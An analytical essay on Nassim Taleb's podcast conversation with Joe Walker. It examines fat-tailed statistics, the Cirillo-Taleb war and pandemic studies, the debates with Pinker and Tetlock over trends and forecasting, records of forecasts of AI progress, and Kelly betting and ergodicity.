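# Joe Walker's conversation with Nassim Taleb on tail risk, forecasting, precaution and AI

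## The conversation and the idea of fat tails

*Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, episode 158 of The Joe Walker Podcast, is a long interview with Nassim Nicholas Taleb released in September 2024. Taleb traded options before he became a writer, and he is a professor of risk engineering at New York University. His books, which he groups under the title *Incerto*, include *Fooled by Randomness* and *The Black Swan*. They deal with how to act when rare, very large events decide the outcome and nobody can estimate their odds well. Joe Walker, the Australian host, says at the outset that Taleb has influenced him "perhaps more than any other thinker", and he had attended Taleb's risk course, the Real World Risk Institute (RWRI). His questions are well informed and mostly friendly. He pushes back in places, including on artificial intelligence, but more often he helps Taleb lay out an argument,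 and most of the serious objections have to come from other sources.

Walker and Taleb begin with how to recognise a domain dominated by extreme events. They then discuss option trading and venture capital, and spend a long time on what Taleb thinks behavioural economists get wrong. Forecasting comes next, followed by the precautionary principle, war and Covid-19. They end with a looser discussion of correlation, IQ testing and the Russian school of probability. AI takes up a small part of the conversation, mostly within the discussion of precaution. Nearly all of these subjects depend on the statistical difference between thin and fat tails.

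### Height and prices

The "tails" of a probability curve are its far ends, where the rare values are. Taleb sorts random quantities into two imaginary countries. In Mediocristan, where tails are thin, no single observation can matter much to the total, while in Extremistan, where tails are fat, one observation can outweigh all the others together. His standard example of a thin-tailed quantity is human height. He tells Walker that somebody in Australia may be 2.4 metres tall, but nobody there is 5 kilometres tall, because people are born to mothers and have limited energy. Prices have no such limit, because two people are free to trade the same object for a dollar or for a billion dollars.

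In his technical book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) uses height and wealth to distinguish thin tails from fat tails. If the heights of two randomly chosen people add up to 4.1 metres, the most likely explanation is that each is about 2.05 metres tall. But if their wealth adds up to $36 million, an even split is very unlikely, and something like $35,999,000 and $1,000 is a better guess.

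On the bell curve, the chance of landing more than three standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the average is 0.00135. The chance of doing so twice in a row is about 1.8 in a million, and the chance of a single deviation twice as large is about one in a billion, so the pair is roughly 1,800 times likelier. If a fat-tailed quantity starts from the same 0.00135 and every doubling of size divides the probability by eight, the single larger deviation has a probability of about 0.00017, which makes it some 90 times likelier than the pair.

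As the tails of a distribution fatten, more observations fall close to the average, and the rare exceptions become much larger. People often think instead that fat tails mean more frequent surprises. On the bell curve, 68% of observations fall within one standard deviation of the average; in fat-tailed cases such as financial markets, Taleb puts the share between 75% and 95%.

### The asymmetry argument

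Walker first asks how anyone can know which country they are in before the first disaster. Taleb answers that evidence can rule out a thin-tailed model but hardly ever a fat-tailed one. A single large enough deviation is enough to reject a thin-tailed model, because under that model it should practically never happen. Taleb saw this in September 1985, when the Plaza Accord, an agreement among five governments to push down the dollar, set off a move of ten standard deviations. A fat-tailed model is consistent with both a crash and a long calm, since a fat-tailed process is calm most of the time. Taleb concludes that one should assume fat tails unless there is a solid reason not to, such as a known physical limit.

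Taleb tells Walker that under a fat-tailed model "nothing can surprise you", which goes a little too far. It is true of fat-tailed models as a family, because some member of the family will fit almost any record. But a long enough period without an extreme event does count against a particular model with specified parameters. Taleb relies on this later, when he agrees that 300 years without a great war would show that the distribution had changed. Shorter quiet periods are also evidence, though weak. A thin-tailed process is calm almost always and a fat-tailed one most of the time, so each quiet year should move a careful observer slightly towards thin tails.

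The consequences of error support assuming fat tails by default better than logic does, since logic alone cannot establish it. Someone who wrongly assumes thin tails may lose everything, which is the ruin that concerns Taleb, whereas someone who wrongly assumes fat tails buys insurance he never needed. Where one error is so much worse than the other, it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on those who assume thin tails. The default is much less convincing where caution itself takes substantial resources. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long argued with Taleb about war, objected in *Fooled by Belligerence* that finite resources have to cover many foreseeable risks, and that people who meet every failed prediction of catastrophe with "Just you wait!" make their assessments "permanently unfalsifiable".

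The exception for physical limits is also vaguer than it sounds. When Walker asks for rules of thumb, Taleb first says "You know it when you see it", then adds that the reason for making an exception must come from knowledge of the process, such as how much energy is available to it. But every real quantity has some limit. No war can kill more people than are alive, yet Taleb counts war among the most fat-tailed things. The exception therefore has to depend on how far the limit is from ordinary values. The tallest people on record were less than twice the average height. The median conflict in Taleb's war data killed about 40,000 people, and the world's population is about 180,000 times that.

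### Where fat tails come from

Besides the absence of a limit, Taleb gives a positive reason to expect fat tails, which is growth by multiplication. Falls from ladders add up. One person's fall does not make the neighbours fall, so the yearly total is a sum of many separate small chances and stays near its average. Infections multiply. If every case infects two others, the tenth round brings 1,024 new cases; if every case infects 2.2 others, it brings 2,656. After twenty rounds the faster outbreak is almost seven times the size of the slower one, from a 10% difference in the rate. (The multiplication has to continue for this to happen. An outbreak that runs into immunity or quarantine after three rounds stays small.)

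Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so when random growth rates multiply, the logarithm of the final size is a sum of random terms. Sums of many independent terms tend towards the bell curve, and a quantity whose logarithm follows the bell curve is called lognormal. A lognormal with low variance, which is how Taleb classifies height, looks like a bell curve. If the variance is high, it behaves like a power law, the family of truly fat-tailed distributions.

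A slightly different starting point gives a power law outright. Let X be a quantity whose chance of exceeding x is e^(−αx), which makes its tail only a little fatter than the bell curve's, and let the final size be W = e^X. W exceeds w exactly when X exceeds log w, which has probability w^(−α). Small, well-behaved differences in X therefore produce very large differences in W. Taleb adds that some fat tails arise in other ways.

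### No typical large event

The α in that formula is the tail exponent. In a power law, the chance of exceeding a large size K is proportional to K^(−α), so a lower α means a fatter tail. Taleb illustrates this with wealth. The ratio of people with more than $10 million to people with more than $5 million is about the same as the ratio of people with more than $20 million to people with more than $10 million. The ratio depends only on α, so it stays the same at higher levels of wealth.

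A rule about averages follows. Once an event has passed K, its chance of also passing some multiple m of K is m^(−α), whatever K was. Adding up those chances gives the average size of all events above K:

average above K = K × α / (α − 1), provided that alpha is greater than 1.

| Tail exponent | Chance that an event past K also passes 2K | Average size above K |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 1.5 K |
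| 2 | 25% | 2 K |
| 1.5 | 35% | 3 K |
| 1.1 | 47% | 11 K |
| 1 or less | 50% or more | no finite average |

Taleb tells Walker that companies with more than 10 million in sales average 15 million, those above 100 million average 150 million, and those above 2 billion average 3 billion. Each average is 1.5 times the threshold, so alpha is 3. The figures are illustrative and imply less concentration than Taleb believes exists. Earlier in the conversation he mentions an estimated alpha of 1.5 for company size and says technology has made concentration much higher than that implies. With an alpha of 1.5, companies above 10 million in sales would average 30 million.

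Human lifespans are thin-tailed. Taleb says a newborn can expect to live about 80 years, and a person of 100 about two more. If lifespans behaved like the companies in his example, a person of 100 could expect another 50 years and a person of 1,000 another 500. He credits the point to Benoit Mandelbrot, the mathematician of fractals, who used to tell him that there is no standard large deviation in Extremistan. Taleb therefore considers "Will there be a war?" a poor question, since the war might kill two people or 600,000. This is the basis of his objection to yes-or-no forecasts.

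### The shadow mean and two thousand years of war

Fat tails also make the average of past observations unreliable. In a sample of 30, an event with a 1% chance is missing about three times out of four. This hardly matters for height, because one extremely tall person would barely change the average. For a fat-tailed quantity, the missing events may account for most of the total. Taleb uses the term shadow mean for the average that the underlying process implies, including extremes that have not yet occurred. It is estimated by working out alpha from the data and then deriving the average from alpha. This is better than averaging the data directly because estimates of alpha stabilize quickly, while the plain average jumps whenever a new record arrives.

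The main application is a study of war that Taleb wrote with the statistician Pasquale Cirillo, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015). They assembled 565 conflicts with more than 3,000 deaths each, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in AD 60 to the war against Islamic State. They also included mass killing by the regimes of Stalin and Mao, to match earlier research. They then measured how far death tolls above a given threshold exceed it on average. This excess rises with the threshold, as the rule about averages implies for a power law. The fitted exponent was about 0.67.

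An alpha below 1 implies an infinite average, which is impossible for war deaths because they cannot exceed the human population. Cirillo and Taleb therefore applied a logarithmic transformation that leaves the death tolls of ordinary wars almost unchanged but sends the upper limit of 7.2 billion deaths to infinity. They fitted the power law to the transformed data and converted the result back, which gave a finite average called the shadow mean. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, with all numbers scaled to today's population, the shadow mean is 36.9 million deaths, compared with an observed average of 17.7 million.

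That is a ratio of about 2. Walker suggests that the true process is "about three times nastier" than the record, and Taleb agrees. The ratio ranges from 1.85 to 2.88 in the 2015 paper, depending on the threshold, and from 3.3 to 3.8 in the version of the study in Taleb's 2020 book, where he warns that the multiple is only a general guideline. It looks much more certain that the record understates the true process than by how much.

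Old casualty figures are notoriously unreliable. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 to 36 million dead. Taleb recalls a French figure of 280,000 for the Algerian war of independence and an Algerian figure of a million. To test whether such uncertainty mattered, Cirillo and Taleb had a computer pick a random number between the low and high estimates for each war, recalculated alpha, and repeated the process. Taleb tells Walker that they created 150,000 such histories. *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, a 2016 essay for a Nobel Foundation symposium, gives the number as 100,000, as does the book. Alpha barely changed in any of the histories, partly because it measures proportions, so doubling every death toll would leave it unchanged. The test is less reassuring about trends over time, because exaggeration that faded over the centuries would look like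 a decline in violence, or hide a rise.

### Eighty quiet years

Cirillo and Taleb also found that large conflicts since 1500 have occurred at random, at a constant average rate, with no visible trend. The time since the last one therefore doesn't change the expected wait for the next. If a war of a given size comes once a century on average, and a century passes without one, the expected wait is still a hundred years.

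Walker puts the average wait for a war with more than 10 million deaths at "a bit over 100 years", and Taleb agrees. This matches the 101.58 years in the book; the 2015 paper gives 133. If such wars occur at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none for t years is e^(−t/m), where m is the average wait. With an average wait of 100 years, the probability of 80 quiet years is e^(−0.8), or about 45%, so a gap that long would be unremarkable. The probability of 300 quiet years is e^(−3), or about 5%, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Taleb sets out this calculation in a footnote, and it is the source of the 300 years that he and Walker mention. Walker speaks of 300 years without a conflict "of the scale of World War II", but the figure applies to wars with more than 10 million deaths. Wars with more than 50 million deaths have an average gap of 345 years in the 2015 paper,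 so the same test would require about a thousand quiet years.

The result also depends on whether past death tolls are scaled up to today's population. Ten million deaths were a far larger share of humanity in the year 800 than they are now, so scaling moves more old wars past the threshold and shortens the average wait.

| Average wait for a war above 10 million deaths | Chance of 80 quiet years | Quiet years needed to reach 5% |
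|---|---|---|
| 100 years (round figure from the interview) | 45% | 300 |
| 133 years (2015 paper, actual deaths) | 55% | 399 |
| 52 years (2015 paper, scaled to population) | 22% | 156 |
| 37 years (2020 book, scaled to population) | 12% | 112 |

*No peace in our time?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if the average wait is about 37 years, the calm since 1945 is more informative than Cirillo and Taleb allow. The objection is fair, although a 12% chance of so long a calm is still too high to meet the usual standard of statistical significance. The data set also includes killing by Mao's regime, which took power in 1949. Treating that killing as a single event with more than 10 million deaths weakens the objection, because it leaves fewer than 80 quiet years to explain.

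Failing to find a trend also does not show that no trend exists. If the rate of great wars had halved in 1945, the probability of eighty quiet years would be 67% instead of 45%, and no statistician could tell from so little evidence whether the rate had changed. Cirillo and Taleb write in the essay that the data are evidence neither for nor against a structural change. Taleb is less careful in conversation. He tells Walker, "Violence did not decline," and a few minutes later agrees to the weaker claim that there are no statistical grounds for saying that it has.

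### Pinker's reply

These arguments target Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which describes a long decline in many kinds of violence and a "Long Peace" between great powers after 1945. Cirillo and Taleb compare Pinker to the historian Henry Buckle, who cited nearly forty years of peace in 1858 as evidence that war was steadily dying out, and credited moral progress. The century that followed was the bloodiest on record. In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb calls the apparent drop after 1945 an optical illusion, because any count that starts at the largest spike in the record will show a fall.

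Pinker's reply addresses an earlier essay by Taleb, not the war study, but much of it still applies. Pinker says that his book describes the past and repeatedly denies that great wars have become impossible. Four of its six historical declines concern things like homicide, slavery and torture, which nobody expects to surge suddenly. On war itself, he cites evidence other than death tolls. Wars between great powers fell to essentially none, conquest of territory almost vanished, conscription declined, and military spending fell as a share of the economy. Rich countries also stopped planning for war with one another. He adds that scholars had noted many of these changes decades earlier, so they are more than a story made up after a lucky period of peace.

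This seems to me the best part of Pinker's case. It is the right kind of evidence by Taleb's own standard, because Taleb allows knowledge of the process to override the default, and Pinker is offering such knowledge. It is less solid now than when Pinker wrote it, since he gave a Russian invasion of Europe as an example of something that had become less likely, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It also bears on how often wars start and is of little help in judging how large they may grow.

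The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Expected deaths from war are the frequency of wars multiplied by their average death toll. Pinker holds that the frequency may have fallen while the worst possible war has become more destructive, and he declines to say whether the world is "safer" overall. Cirillo and Taleb reply that extreme wars account for almost all of the average, so anyone who is unsure about the extremes is unsure about violence overall. They are right if "violence" means expected deaths, but their argument does not affect the claim that France and Germany are less likely to fight than they were in 1910.

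Later statistical work has not settled whether war changed. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) finds that the 95 wars between states since 1823 closely fit a simple model in which the rate of wars and the distribution of their sizes stay constant, though it notes that opposing trends may be cancelling out. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of forecasting research, also sees no clear trend, but it relies largely on Cirillo and Taleb's own paper. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists studies that do find a break, around 1950 or 1965, with the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 as other candidates. The wide spread of these dates is a reason for caution, because a search through a short, erratic record will often find some year that divides it well. Only a few of the 95 wars were large, so the record is especially thin for the wars that matter most.

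## Why Taleb distrusts forecasts of rare events

The main target of Taleb's objection to yes-or-no questions is superforecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research programme, which scores people on how well they assign probabilities to well-defined questions. The programme grew out of tournaments that the US intelligence community funded. Contestants estimated, for example, how likely the Assad regime in Syria was to collapse in 2013. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports results for more than 400 questions over four years. The programme's forecasters had average error scores 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

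The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Taleb argues that tournaments score forecasts on whether a defined event happened, while people's gains and losses depend on how large it was. This difference hardly matters with thin tails, but with fat tails the chance of an event is a poor guide to the expected loss. So even if some people forecast better than others, their good scores don't necessarily mean good decisions.

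### The bullish trader who bet on a fall

In *Fooled by Randomness* a trader tells his boss that the market will probably go up. The boss then discovers that the trader stands to profit if it goes down, and gets angry. Some invented numbers show why the trader is consistent. Suppose that each week the market has an 80% chance of rising 1% and a 20% chance of falling 10%. The average result is 0.8 × 1% − 0.2 × 10%, a loss of 1.2%. Someone who bets $1 million on a fall loses $10,000 in four weeks out of five and makes $100,000 in the fifth, so he ends up $60,000 ahead. A colleague with the same forecast who buys the market ends up $60,000 behind, and their Brier scores are identical. (The 80% forecast is still useful to the trader, who needs it along with the sizes of the two moves to work out his bet.)

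*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) gives an example with a more complicated payoff. A fund predicts that daily market moves will average less than one unit, and each day it earns 1 − x², where x is that day's move. In a week of five moves of 1 and two of 0, it makes 2. In a week of six moves of 0 and one of 5, it loses 18. The average move is 0.71 in both weeks, so the prediction was right both times. Taleb says that XIV, a real investment product of this kind, collapsed in February 2018. He also says that Morgan Stanley correctly foresaw a housing collapse but lost $10 billion on its hedge against it. The hedge made money in a mild decline and lost heavily in a severe one.

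Walker offers the example of Winston Churchill, who was wrong about the gold standard, India and the Gallipoli landings, and would probably have had a terrible Brier score, but was right about Hitler's intentions, where it mattered most. Taleb agrees, and calls Napoleon the reverse case, a man who was good only at winning battles. The Churchill example is weak evidence because Walker picked him knowing how the 1930s ended, and a man who makes many bold predictions will sometimes be right about a big one. Whether Hitler meant to go to war was also close to a yes-or-no question. The example supports giving more weight to questions with more at stake, which a scoring rule could do.

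### How far probability and expected loss diverge

Taleb's paper formalizes this by comparing two quantities. Let X be the size of the loss, f(x) its probability density and K a high threshold.

expected loss from events above K = ∫ x f(x) dx, taken from K to infinity

shortcut = K × P(X > K)

The shortcut treats every event above K as if it were exactly size K. The true figure divided by the shortcut is the average size of events above K, as a multiple of K. Under the bell curve, this ratio falls towards 1 as K rises, from 1.36 when the chance of exceeding K is 1 in 10 to 1.06 when it is 1 in 10,000. Under a power law, the ratio tends to α/(α − 1), by the rule about averages in Extremistan, and stays there however high K goes. When α is 1.15, the ratio is about 7.7.

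With that alpha, about 90% of observations fall below the average. A forecaster who always gives a 90% chance to "the next event will be smaller than average" would have a Brier score of about 0.09. That looks excellent, but the forecaster could achieve it without knowing anything about the one event in ten that is above average, which may be larger than the other nine combined. Such easy questions cannot explain why superforecasters outscored their rivals, since both groups answered the same questions.

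The ratio also bears on the finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people overestimate small probabilities. In their experiments, the subjects knew the odds and the prize was a fixed sum, but real floods and epidemics have no fixed size. If alpha is 1.15, someone who treats a 1% risk as though it were 7.7% has the expected loss right, but a psychologist who asks only about the probability will record a bias. Taleb shows that such a judgement could be sensible, but not that people make it for that reason. Walker had talked with Kahneman in 2023, in *Daniel Kahneman — Dyads, And Other Mysteries*. By Taleb's account, Kahneman accepted on the show that the results do not carry over to fat tails, as he had already told Taleb in private, though he spoke of "Taleb's world". Taleb himself thinks the results hold up in the laboratory.

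Taleb adds that probability and expected loss can move in opposite directions. For example, a lognormal quantity can become more variable while its average stays fixed. As the standard deviation of its logarithm rises from 0.5 to 2, its chance of exceeding the average falls from 40% to 16%, but the share of the average that comes from those outcomes rises from 60% to 84%. He compares this to a riskier start-up, which is less likely to succeed but pays more if it does.

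In the interview, Taleb says that a bet paying a fixed sum on a large move loses value when tails fatten, although beginners in option trading expect it to gain value. This is true only for moderately large moves. Under a common fat-tailed curve with the same spread as the bell curve (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the chance of landing more than one standard deviation above the average is 9% instead of 16%, but the chance of landing more than three above it is 0.7% instead of 0.135%. For the rarest events, fatter tails increase both the probability and the loss.

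### From growth rates to pandemic deaths

Taleb also gives Walker the example of someone who is good at forecasting how fast Covid spreads. The number of deaths depends on the exponential of that rate. Over 60 days, continuous growth of 10% a day multiplies an outbreak by e^6, or about 403. Growth of 12% a day multiplies it by e^7.2, or about 1,339, so an error of two percentage points changes the toll by more than a factor of three. Errors in opposite directions do not cancel. If the rate is equally likely to be 8% or 12%, the outbreak grows 122-fold or 1,339-fold, which average about 730, well above the 403 that the average rate implies.

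*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) concludes that uncertainty about the growth rate raises the expected number of deaths. Sixty days of unchecked growth is an extreme assumption, since frightened people stay at home and governments act. Taleb and his co-authors also use these reactions to argue against forecasting, because a forecast that prompts people to act may prevent the deaths it predicted, so nobody can judge it by its accuracy.

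Their estimate of how fat the tail is comes from *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020), which covers 72 epidemics and pandemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average toll is 4.9 million, but half of the events killed no more than about 76,000. Using the method of their war study, Cirillo and Taleb fitted a power law to the roughly 25 events above 200,000 deaths and found a tail exponent of about 0.6. (Taleb tells Walker it is "half".) The shadow mean of these large events is 20.1 million deaths, compared with an observed average of 13.9 million.

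Cirillo and Taleb estimate 1/α at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so an α of exactly 1 is only 1.2 standard errors away. The data leave little doubt that the tail is very fat, but some doubt about whether α is below 1, the level at which the uncapped average becomes infinite. They also made 10,000 copies of the data, changing each death toll at random by up to 20%, and the estimates stayed on the same side of 1. This test addresses errors in the records, but it cannot make up for the small number of large pandemics.

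The epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two co-authors, who had declared Covid forecasting a failure, objected that the data set leaves out tens of millions of outbreaks with a couple of deaths each. Taleb and colleagues replied that the method's whole purpose is to study extremes. They are right about alpha, which describes only the large events. But the missing outbreaks affect the estimate of how likely a new outbreak is to become large, which a health official facing an unfamiliar virus also needs to know.

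Taleb thinks the forecasters were wrong to issue a single number for Covid deaths, and Ioannidis was wrong to complain when the number turned out wrong, because about 95% of observations in such a domain fall below the mean. Taleb and colleagues call any variable with an alpha of 1 or less "simply not forecastable", and suggest treating anything up to 2.5 the same way in practice. At an alpha of about 1.13, the average of 10^14 observations is only as reliable as the average of 30 from a bell curve. They recommend estimating the shape of the tail instead of forecasting a single number. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom they quote, agreed that "point forecasts are close to useless", but added that "distributional forecasts are really hard".

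### Whether yes-or-no forecasts have any value

Walker asks Taleb whether binary forecasts have "some value", and Taleb grants them little beyond elections. In his own paper, he also accepts them for whether a patient will survive a disease and whether a particular customer will buy a product, but not for epidemics or the economic effects of an election.

Tetlock and colleagues reply that Taleb criticises them for something they never attempted. They wanted to improve the judgement of intelligence analysts, who learn only if the answers arrive soon, so the organisers picked questions with an estimated likelihood between 10% and 90%. In their view, Taleb presents a false choice between better short-run forecasts and preparation for catastrophe, because small naval clashes in the South China Sea, for example, may be an early warning of a much larger war. They ask what a prudent president would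 have done in the autumn of 2019 if briefings had raised his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) ask in return whether anyone would act differently if the chance of a South China Sea conflict went from 15% to 17%. A better estimate is useful when it crosses the point at which somebody would act, and each side has chosen numbers that suit its case.

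Tetlock and colleagues also borrow a framework from signal detection theory, which compares the share of real threats that set off an alarm with the share of harmless cases that do. In their illustration, ordinary forecasters who want to catch half of all real threats must accept false alarms in 31% of harmless cases, and superforecasters in only 16%. Better forecasting reduces the false alarms needed to catch a given share of threats, while Taleb is concerned with how many false alarms society should accept, so the two are compatible in principle. But the benefit shrinks for anyone as cautious as Taleb. To catch 99% of threats, ordinary forecasters must accept false alarms in 96% of harmless cases, and superforecasters in 90%.

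Even these figures hold only for events that are not very rare. Tetlock and colleagues expect the gains from their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and said in 2022 that nobody had yet tested superforecasters on tail risks. But they point out that no government can prepare for every imaginable catastrophe, and that choosing among them takes some judgement of probability, even if nobody writes down a number.

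Taleb and Tetlock tried to settle the matter in a joint paper in 2013, but they now disagree about what it said. Tetlock and colleagues say it recognised that the two programmes are complementary, though they admit it failed to integrate them. Taleb and colleagues say it made "the exact opposite" point, and that this was why Taleb refused to join the intelligence tournament.

Taleb and colleagues overstate their case when they write that being good at predicting the chance of crossing a threshold "provides no information" on the expected loss beyond it. In their own formula, the expected loss is K × P × α/(α − 1), where K is the threshold and P is the chance of crossing it, so for a given alpha, doubling P doubles the loss. Suppose that wars with more than a million deaths have an alpha of 1.5, so that they kill 3 million people on average. If the chance of one in the next decade is 2%, the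 expected toll is 60,000, and if the chance is 4%, it is 120,000. But if alpha is really 1.2, the average such war kills 6 million, and both expected tolls double. An error about the tail, which a Brier score will not reveal, can therefore distort the estimate as much as an error about the probability.

The damage is greater when someone starts from a probability and works out the size of the corresponding event, as banks do when they calculate the loss they will exceed only 1% of the time. Under the bell curve, lowering the probability from 1% to 0.5% raises the threshold by 11%, from 2.33 to 2.58 standard deviations. Under a power law with an alpha of 0.6, the same change more than triples the threshold.

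One remedy is to ask forecasters to divide 100% probability among ranges of size, such as fewer than 1,000 deaths, 1,000 to 100,000, and so on. Tetlock and colleagues accept that tail questions need full distributions like this, and a scoring rule that penalizes people for dismissing rare events. The Brier score hardly does so. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a penalty of 0.98 and one who gave it 0.01% gets 1.00, whereas a logarithmic score gives them penalties of 4.6 and 9.2. Asking for distributions and scoring them this way answers much of Taleb's complaint, though the highest range has no upper limit and its average still depends on alpha. Forecasters could estimate how likely an event is to reach that range, and tail statistics could be used to estimate how much larger it might get.

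### The rich forecaster

Taleb's distrust also comes from how people earn their money. Skin in the game, the title of one of his books, means bearing the losses as well as the gains from one's own decisions or advice. Walker asks why options that pay off in a crash are still cheap when Taleb's ideas are well known. Taleb answers that people who trade their own money are fairly rational, but a fund manager has to show frequent gains to keep his job. The easy way to get them is to sell protection against large moves, which brings in steady income until one comes.

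He is just as critical of venture capitalists, who he says make their money by hyping an idea and cashing in as new investors arrive at higher prices, often before the company has earned any profit. He says their skill is mostly in "packaging". He offers no figures for this. Taleb's paper presents venture capital more favourably, as a case where a very low chance of success can still justify an investment.

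Walker then asks how much it counts as evidence that Taleb has made a lot of money while there are no "fabulously rich superforecasters". Taleb replies that people who are good at forecasting, such as those in banks, are never rich. This proves little, because by his own account fund managers and venture capitalists can get rich without foresight, which makes wealth a poor measure of it. Knowing whether Assad would fall in 2013 offered no obvious way to get rich, and anyone who does find a profitable method has good reason to keep it secret.

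Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to be open about the performance of his tail-hedging strategies. Taleb and colleagues answer that qualified investors could always see the returns, and that it is unscientific to base a general claim on a single track record. They then ask of the superforecasters, "why aren't they so rich?"

Taleb tells Walker that it would be "very interesting" if superforecasters made money other than by being paid to forecast. That remark is out of date, because AI forecasters have since done it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports that one company's system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and that another company was beating the stock market by 25%. The Kalshi profits don't refute Taleb's underlying argument, because contracts there typically pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and he agrees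 that probability is what counts for such bets. Stock returns are a better test, but, as Taleb would readily agree, a short record may hide the risk of a rare large loss. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers still have to find out how quickly this success fades on other kinds.

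### The record on AI

Kahneman told Walker in 2023 that forecasting the development of AI "makes very little sense". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% in September.

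This supports Taleb in one respect, because a good record on geopolitical questions did not carry over to a field where growth compounds. Todd attributes many of his own early errors to the growth rate he assumed. He had set his estimates halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024.

These misses are poor evidence for the rest of Taleb's argument. The forecasts were of quantities, so the errors did not come from the gap between yes-or-no questions and payoffs. A test score cannot exceed 100%, which rules out a fat tail. The revenue forecast was wrong by months, while a forecast of pandemic deaths can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The misses are also not independent, because many of them resulted from a single surprise, the faster trend.

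Some forecasters also came fairly close, which suggests that the subject is not beyond forecasting. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme, instead overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, by Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

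## Ruin and the precautionary principle

Taleb proposes working out which losses would be ruinous and avoiding whatever could cause them, instead of trying to forecast rare events. He introduces the idea on The Joe Walker Podcast by describing a Twitter quarrel with the behavioural economist Richard Thaler over a bet with a 55% chance of winning and a 45% chance of losing. By Taleb's account, Thaler could not see how a rational person might refuse it. Taleb answers that people take risks like this all their lives, so they have to judge the whole series. He compares this to smoking, where one cigarette gives some pleasure at almost no risk but nobody smokes only one.

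### A good bet that loses money

Suppose the bet pays even odds and a gambler stakes half of her wealth every time. Her expected gain is 5% of her wealth per round. But a win multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5, and in the long run she wins 55 rounds in every 100. Her wealth therefore changes by a factor of

1.5^0.55 × 0.5^0.45 ≈ 0.915

per round, a loss of about 8.5%. After 100 rounds with 55 wins, $1,000 has become 14 cents. The average over all possible gamblers is about $131,500, because the 4% or so who win at least 64 rounds finish ahead, a few of them with enormous sums.

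If she stakes a tenth of her wealth instead, the factor is 1.1^0.55 × 0.9^0.45, or about 1.005, and her $1,000 typically grows to $1,650. Under the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that Taleb cites, a tenth is the stake that makes her wealth grow fastest in the long run. Her wealth shrinks if she stakes more than roughly a fifth.

Walker sums up the argument as "If you keep taking those bets, you'll eventually blow up." That is true only if the stakes are large compared with the gambler's wealth. Someone who starts with ten dollars and always bets one dollar has a (0.45/0.55)^10 chance of ever going broke, about 13%, because her winnings tend to accumulate. With two-dollar bets the chance is 37%, and with five-dollar bets 67%. Taleb agrees with Walker's summary but adds, more accurately, that he could probably take the bet for a dollar and certainly not for a million. A person who expects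 many such bets also has more reason to accept small ones than someone offered only one, since repetition makes a small advantage reliable.

### The dispute over ergodicity

A process is ergodic if the average over many parallel cases equals the average of one case over time. The half-wealth bet is not ergodic, because the crowd's average wealth rises while nearly every gambler in it goes broke. The physicist Ole Peters, whom Walker had interviewed in 2021, argues in *The ergodicity problem in economics* that economic theory assumes ergodicity indiscriminately. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) sets out the alternative, in which people maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth.

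Economists object that they could already explain why people refuse such bets. Expected utility theory, their standard account of choice under risk, allows an extra dollar to matter less to someone who is richer. Under this theory, someone whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth refuses the half-wealth stake for the reason given above. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) shows that, in a simple investment problem, expected utility theory and growth maximisation agree in this logarithmic case and differ in all others. Maximising growth can also be rather reckless. If shares return six percentage points more than a safe asset, with a volatility of 20%, a growth maximiser puts 150% of her wealth into shares, borrowing the extra 50%. An investor who is three times as risk-averse puts in 50%.

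Toda also complains that Peters's approach makes few testable predictions and gives no guidance on how to save and invest from youth to retirement. *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) also criticizes the approach. But the dispute is about the foundations of economics, and Taleb needs only the arithmetic, which both sides accept. He tells Walker that the Kelly criterion is just one way to get the result, and that his own aim is survival rather than growth.

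### When precaution overrides costs and benefits

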